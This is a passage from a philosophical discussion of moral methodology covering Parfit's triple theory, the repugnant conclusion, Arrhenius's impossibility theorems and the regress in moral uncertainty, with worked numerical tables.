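All four differences went in the predicted direction, though the third was only just significant. When Hank could earn $5 million, a distinct group of participants also said that he should give the neighbours half of it, as one would expect if they were imagining a bargain. An earlier experiment in *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) also suggested that people imagine a bargain. Participants were asked about a man paid to paint an unreachable neighbour's house. Imagined bargaining predicted their answers better than a fixed rule or a comparison of total benefits, because they approved only if he gave the neighbour a large enough share.

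These results show that the stakes affect moral judgements, but not that people were saving effort. Wu and colleagues did not measure effort or limit anyone's time, and they suggest that later experiments should. A participant could have used the same method in both versions, weighing every patient's needs, and cared more about the order when a delay became dangerous.

Lieder, Cheung and Maier raise a deeper problem in *What is Morality for?*: the same rules and shortcuts could be treated as approximations, requiring less effort, to a different ideal, such as producing the best consequences. The finding that people switch methods would then fit either ideal. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why people condemn acts that harm nobody, and that bargaining favours whoever would lose least by walking away. A worker with no alternative, for example, may agree to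 a miserable wage that many people still think it wrong to offer.

The theory describes what the survivor is likely to do but doesn't recommend anything. Because his case is unusual and a lot is at stake, he will probably imagine asking the dead man to release him rather than just follow the rule about promises. If the man cared about his club, he would probably refuse. The patients would have little influence in this imagined negotiation because they have nothing to offer him.

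### Parfit's convergence

Levine and colleagues call their account a "triple theory" after one that Parfit defended in *On What Matters* (2011). Parfit's is about what is right, and it combines three theories that philosophers usually treat as competitors:

- **Kantian.** Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
- **Contractualist.** Everyone ought to follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This is T. M. Scanlon's theory.
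- **Rule consequentialist.** Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.

Parfit argued that the Kantian formula leads to the consequentialist one, roughly as follows:

1. Some principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
2. Everyone therefore has strong impartial reasons to choose those principles.
3. Nobody has personal reasons strong enough to make that choice irrational.
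4. Nobody could say the same of any significantly worse set of principles, because some people would have decisive reasons against choosing it.
5. So the principles that everyone could rationally will are the ones that would make things go best.

He then argued that nobody could reasonably reject these principles either, and concluded that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists had been "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

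The third step is the hardest to accept. Suppose the best principle requires a rescuer to save five strangers and let one woman drown. Parfit thought she could rationally choose either to save herself or to accept a principle that saves the five. If some sacrifice is too great for a person to choose rationally, the argument fails for principles that demand it.

The main objection, though, is that the theories agree only because Parfit rewrote them. Kant asked whether a person could will his own maxim as a universal law, whereas Parfit asks which principles everyone could choose. Scanlon originally counted only individuals' own complaints against a principle. In his example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station, and rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon would stop the broadcast, because no single viewer's complaint is as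 serious as that of Jones, who would otherwise spend an hour in agony. A consequentialist who adds up the viewers' disappointment may have to let Jones wait. Parfit urged Scanlon to drop the restriction to individual complaints, but many contractualists regard it as the point of their theory.

Parfit could reply that each side should accept these changes as improvements on its own terms. Even then, his agreement leaves out Smart, who judged acts, not rules, by their results. On Parfit's theory, the survivor should ask which principle about secret deathbed promises would work best if everyone accepted it. That principle would probably require him to keep his promise unless the need is extreme, so that the dying can rely on their friends. Smart would call this rule-worship when breaking the promise would do more good, so the original dispute remains.

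### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit also found the best-known case in which the methods clash. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked how to compare possible populations of different sizes, and found that an attractive theory led to what he called the repugnant conclusion. This is the claim that for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living.

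A numerical example shows how it arises. A welfare level of 0 means a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, 3 means it is barely worth living, and 100 means it is excellent.

| Population | Members | Total welfare (billions) | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 101, and 990 billion others at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Z | The same 1,000 billion people, all at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

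Someone who values simplicity might adopt the total view, that the better population is the one with more total welfare. This view needs only one principle, and it ranks Z first. The average view is just as simple, but it ranks A first. It also has ugly implications of its own. Suppose we must add either a million people at −10 or 10 billion people at 10 to population A. The first addition leaves the average at about 99.99 and the second lowers it to 55, so on the average view it is better to add the people whose lives are not worth living. Simplicity therefore rules out complicated theories but doesn't settle the choice between these two.

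Intuition seems to favour A over Z. But A+ seems better than A, because the original people are all slightly better off and the extra people have lives worth living. Z in turn seems better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. These three judgements form a cycle, so if "better than" is transitive, as Huemer's formal intuitions imply, at least one of them is wrong. Huemer has used an argument of this form to defend the repugnant conclusion. He doubts our reaction to Z because nobody can really imagine so many people.

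Voting among moral views doesn't remove the circular ranking either. Suppose someone divides her credence equally among the total view, the average view and a third view that counts only the people who exist in all three populations. Those people have a welfare of 100 in A, 101 in A+ and 3 in Z.

| View | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Z | A+ | A |
| Average | A | Z | A+ |
| Existing people only | A+ | A | Z |

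When the three theories vote, A beats Z, Z beats A+, and A+ beats A, each by two votes to one. Majority voting therefore produces the same circular ranking as intuition.

Expected choiceworthiness gives a definite answer, but the total view largely determines it. Suppose a person splits her credence between the total and average views, and counts a billion units of total welfare as equal to one unit of average welfare. A scores 97 points higher than Z on the average view, and Z scores 2,000 points higher than A on the total view, so Z wins if her credence in the total view is above about 5%. If both populations were 1,000 times as large, the margin on the average view would stay the same and the margin on the total view would grow to two million, so a credence of about 1 in 20,600 in the total view would be enough. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed in 2017 that this happens quite generally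 when populations are large. Delegates in a moral parliament might find a compromise, but only if there were a third population to choose.

Imagined agreement is no easier to apply here, since people who will exist only if we choose Z can't negotiate over whether to choose it. Lloyd's *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* lists judgements about future generations among those that Levine and colleagues' theory can't easily explain.

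### Impossibility theorems

A cleverer theory might avoid the repugnant conclusion without the average view's faults. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems that severely limit this hope. One of them, published in 2011, uses five conditions, which say roughly the following:

1. **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.
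2. **Non-extreme priority.** A very large gain for enough people can make up for a slight loss to one person.
3. **Non-elitism.** Lowering one of the best-off people slightly can be worthwhile if it raises enough worse-off people to her new level.
4. **Weak non-sadism.** There is some number of people with bad lives whom it would never be better to add than any number of people with lives worth living.
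5. **Weak quality addition.** Adding some large enough group of people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of people with terrible lives together with any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions if "at least as good as" is transitive. The fifth condition is weaker than a ban on the repugnant conclusion, because it applies only when the population with lives barely worth living also includes terrible lives. Someone who accepts that Z is better than A may therefore still find the fifth condition hard to give up.

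The theorem allows for a true theory about populations, but any such theory must violate a condition that almost everyone finds compelling, break transitivity, or reject a background assumption, such as that a series of small steps connects excellent lives with barely good ones. Philosophers have tried each of these options. A person whose intuitions support all five conditions and transitivity knows from the proof that some of these intuitions are mistaken, but not which ones.

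In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement in *Utilitas*, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that implying the repugnant conclusion is not enough to show that a theory is inadequate. They did not all accept the conclusion, and they had different reasons for signing. They mainly wanted the field to stop requiring theories to avoid the conclusion in order to be considered, partly because the impossibility theorems show that every theory has some unwelcome result.

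The twenty-nine people who signed the statement chose to do so, so they can't be assumed to represent their profession, and their agreement doesn't make the total view more likely to be true. They did reject the idea that a single strong intuition about a case is enough to refute a whole theory. Williamson recommends the same for other parts of philosophy, and Nye would go further.

### Choosing a method needs a method

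Someone who rejects the joint statement must explain why an intuition about Z should have a veto, which requires a standard for judging methods. Moral uncertainty leads to the same difficulty. When the survivor divided his credence among three theories, maximizing expected choiceworthiness meant giving the gold to the hospital, while Nash bargaining meant giving it to the dead man's daughter. If he is unsure which procedure is right, he could give each a credence and maximize the expected score again, but that would assume that maximizing is correct, which is part of what he is unsure about. Any other rule for choosing between them raises the same question, so he may never reach a verdict.

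Brian Weatherson, who holds that moral doubts don't change what a person ought to do, thinks this regress supports his view. To end the regress, anyone who wants the survivor's duty to depend on the survivor's own moral beliefs must eventually appeal to some rule that applies to him whether he believes it or not. Weatherson sees no reason why the true moral theory can't apply to him in the same way. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who asks what to do because he can't tell what is right.

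Andrew Sepielli accepts that there are higher levels of uncertainty but denies that a person has to work through all of them. On his view, an act is rational relative to a particular set of a person's beliefs. Sending the gold to the hospital could be rational relative to the survivor's credences in moral theories, and irrational relative to a wider set that includes his doubts about procedures. These are answers to different questions, so they don't contradict each other, and the survivor can act rationally in one sense while still uncertain at a higher level. But he can send the gold to only one place, so he still has to decide which answer to act on.

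Philip Trammell showed in 2021 that the regress can sometimes settle by itself. In an invented example, an option scores 12 on one theory and 0 on another, and the survivor thinks each theory equally likely. He is also evenly divided between two procedures. One averages the scores, which gives 6. The other is more cautious and takes the midpoint between the average and the worst score, which gives 3. Since he doesn't know which result to use, he applies both procedures to 6 and 3, and so on.

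| Level | Average | Cautious procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 4.13 | 3.94 |
| 4 | 4.03 | 3.98 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both scores approach 4. He can treat 4 as the option's value without deciding which procedure is right.

Trammell's result requires procedures that give numerical scores on a common scale, and it needs further conditions for the gap to close. A Borda count only ranks the survivor's options, so he can't simply add it to the list of procedures. If he doubts one of the conditions, he again needs a way to decide whether to rely on it.
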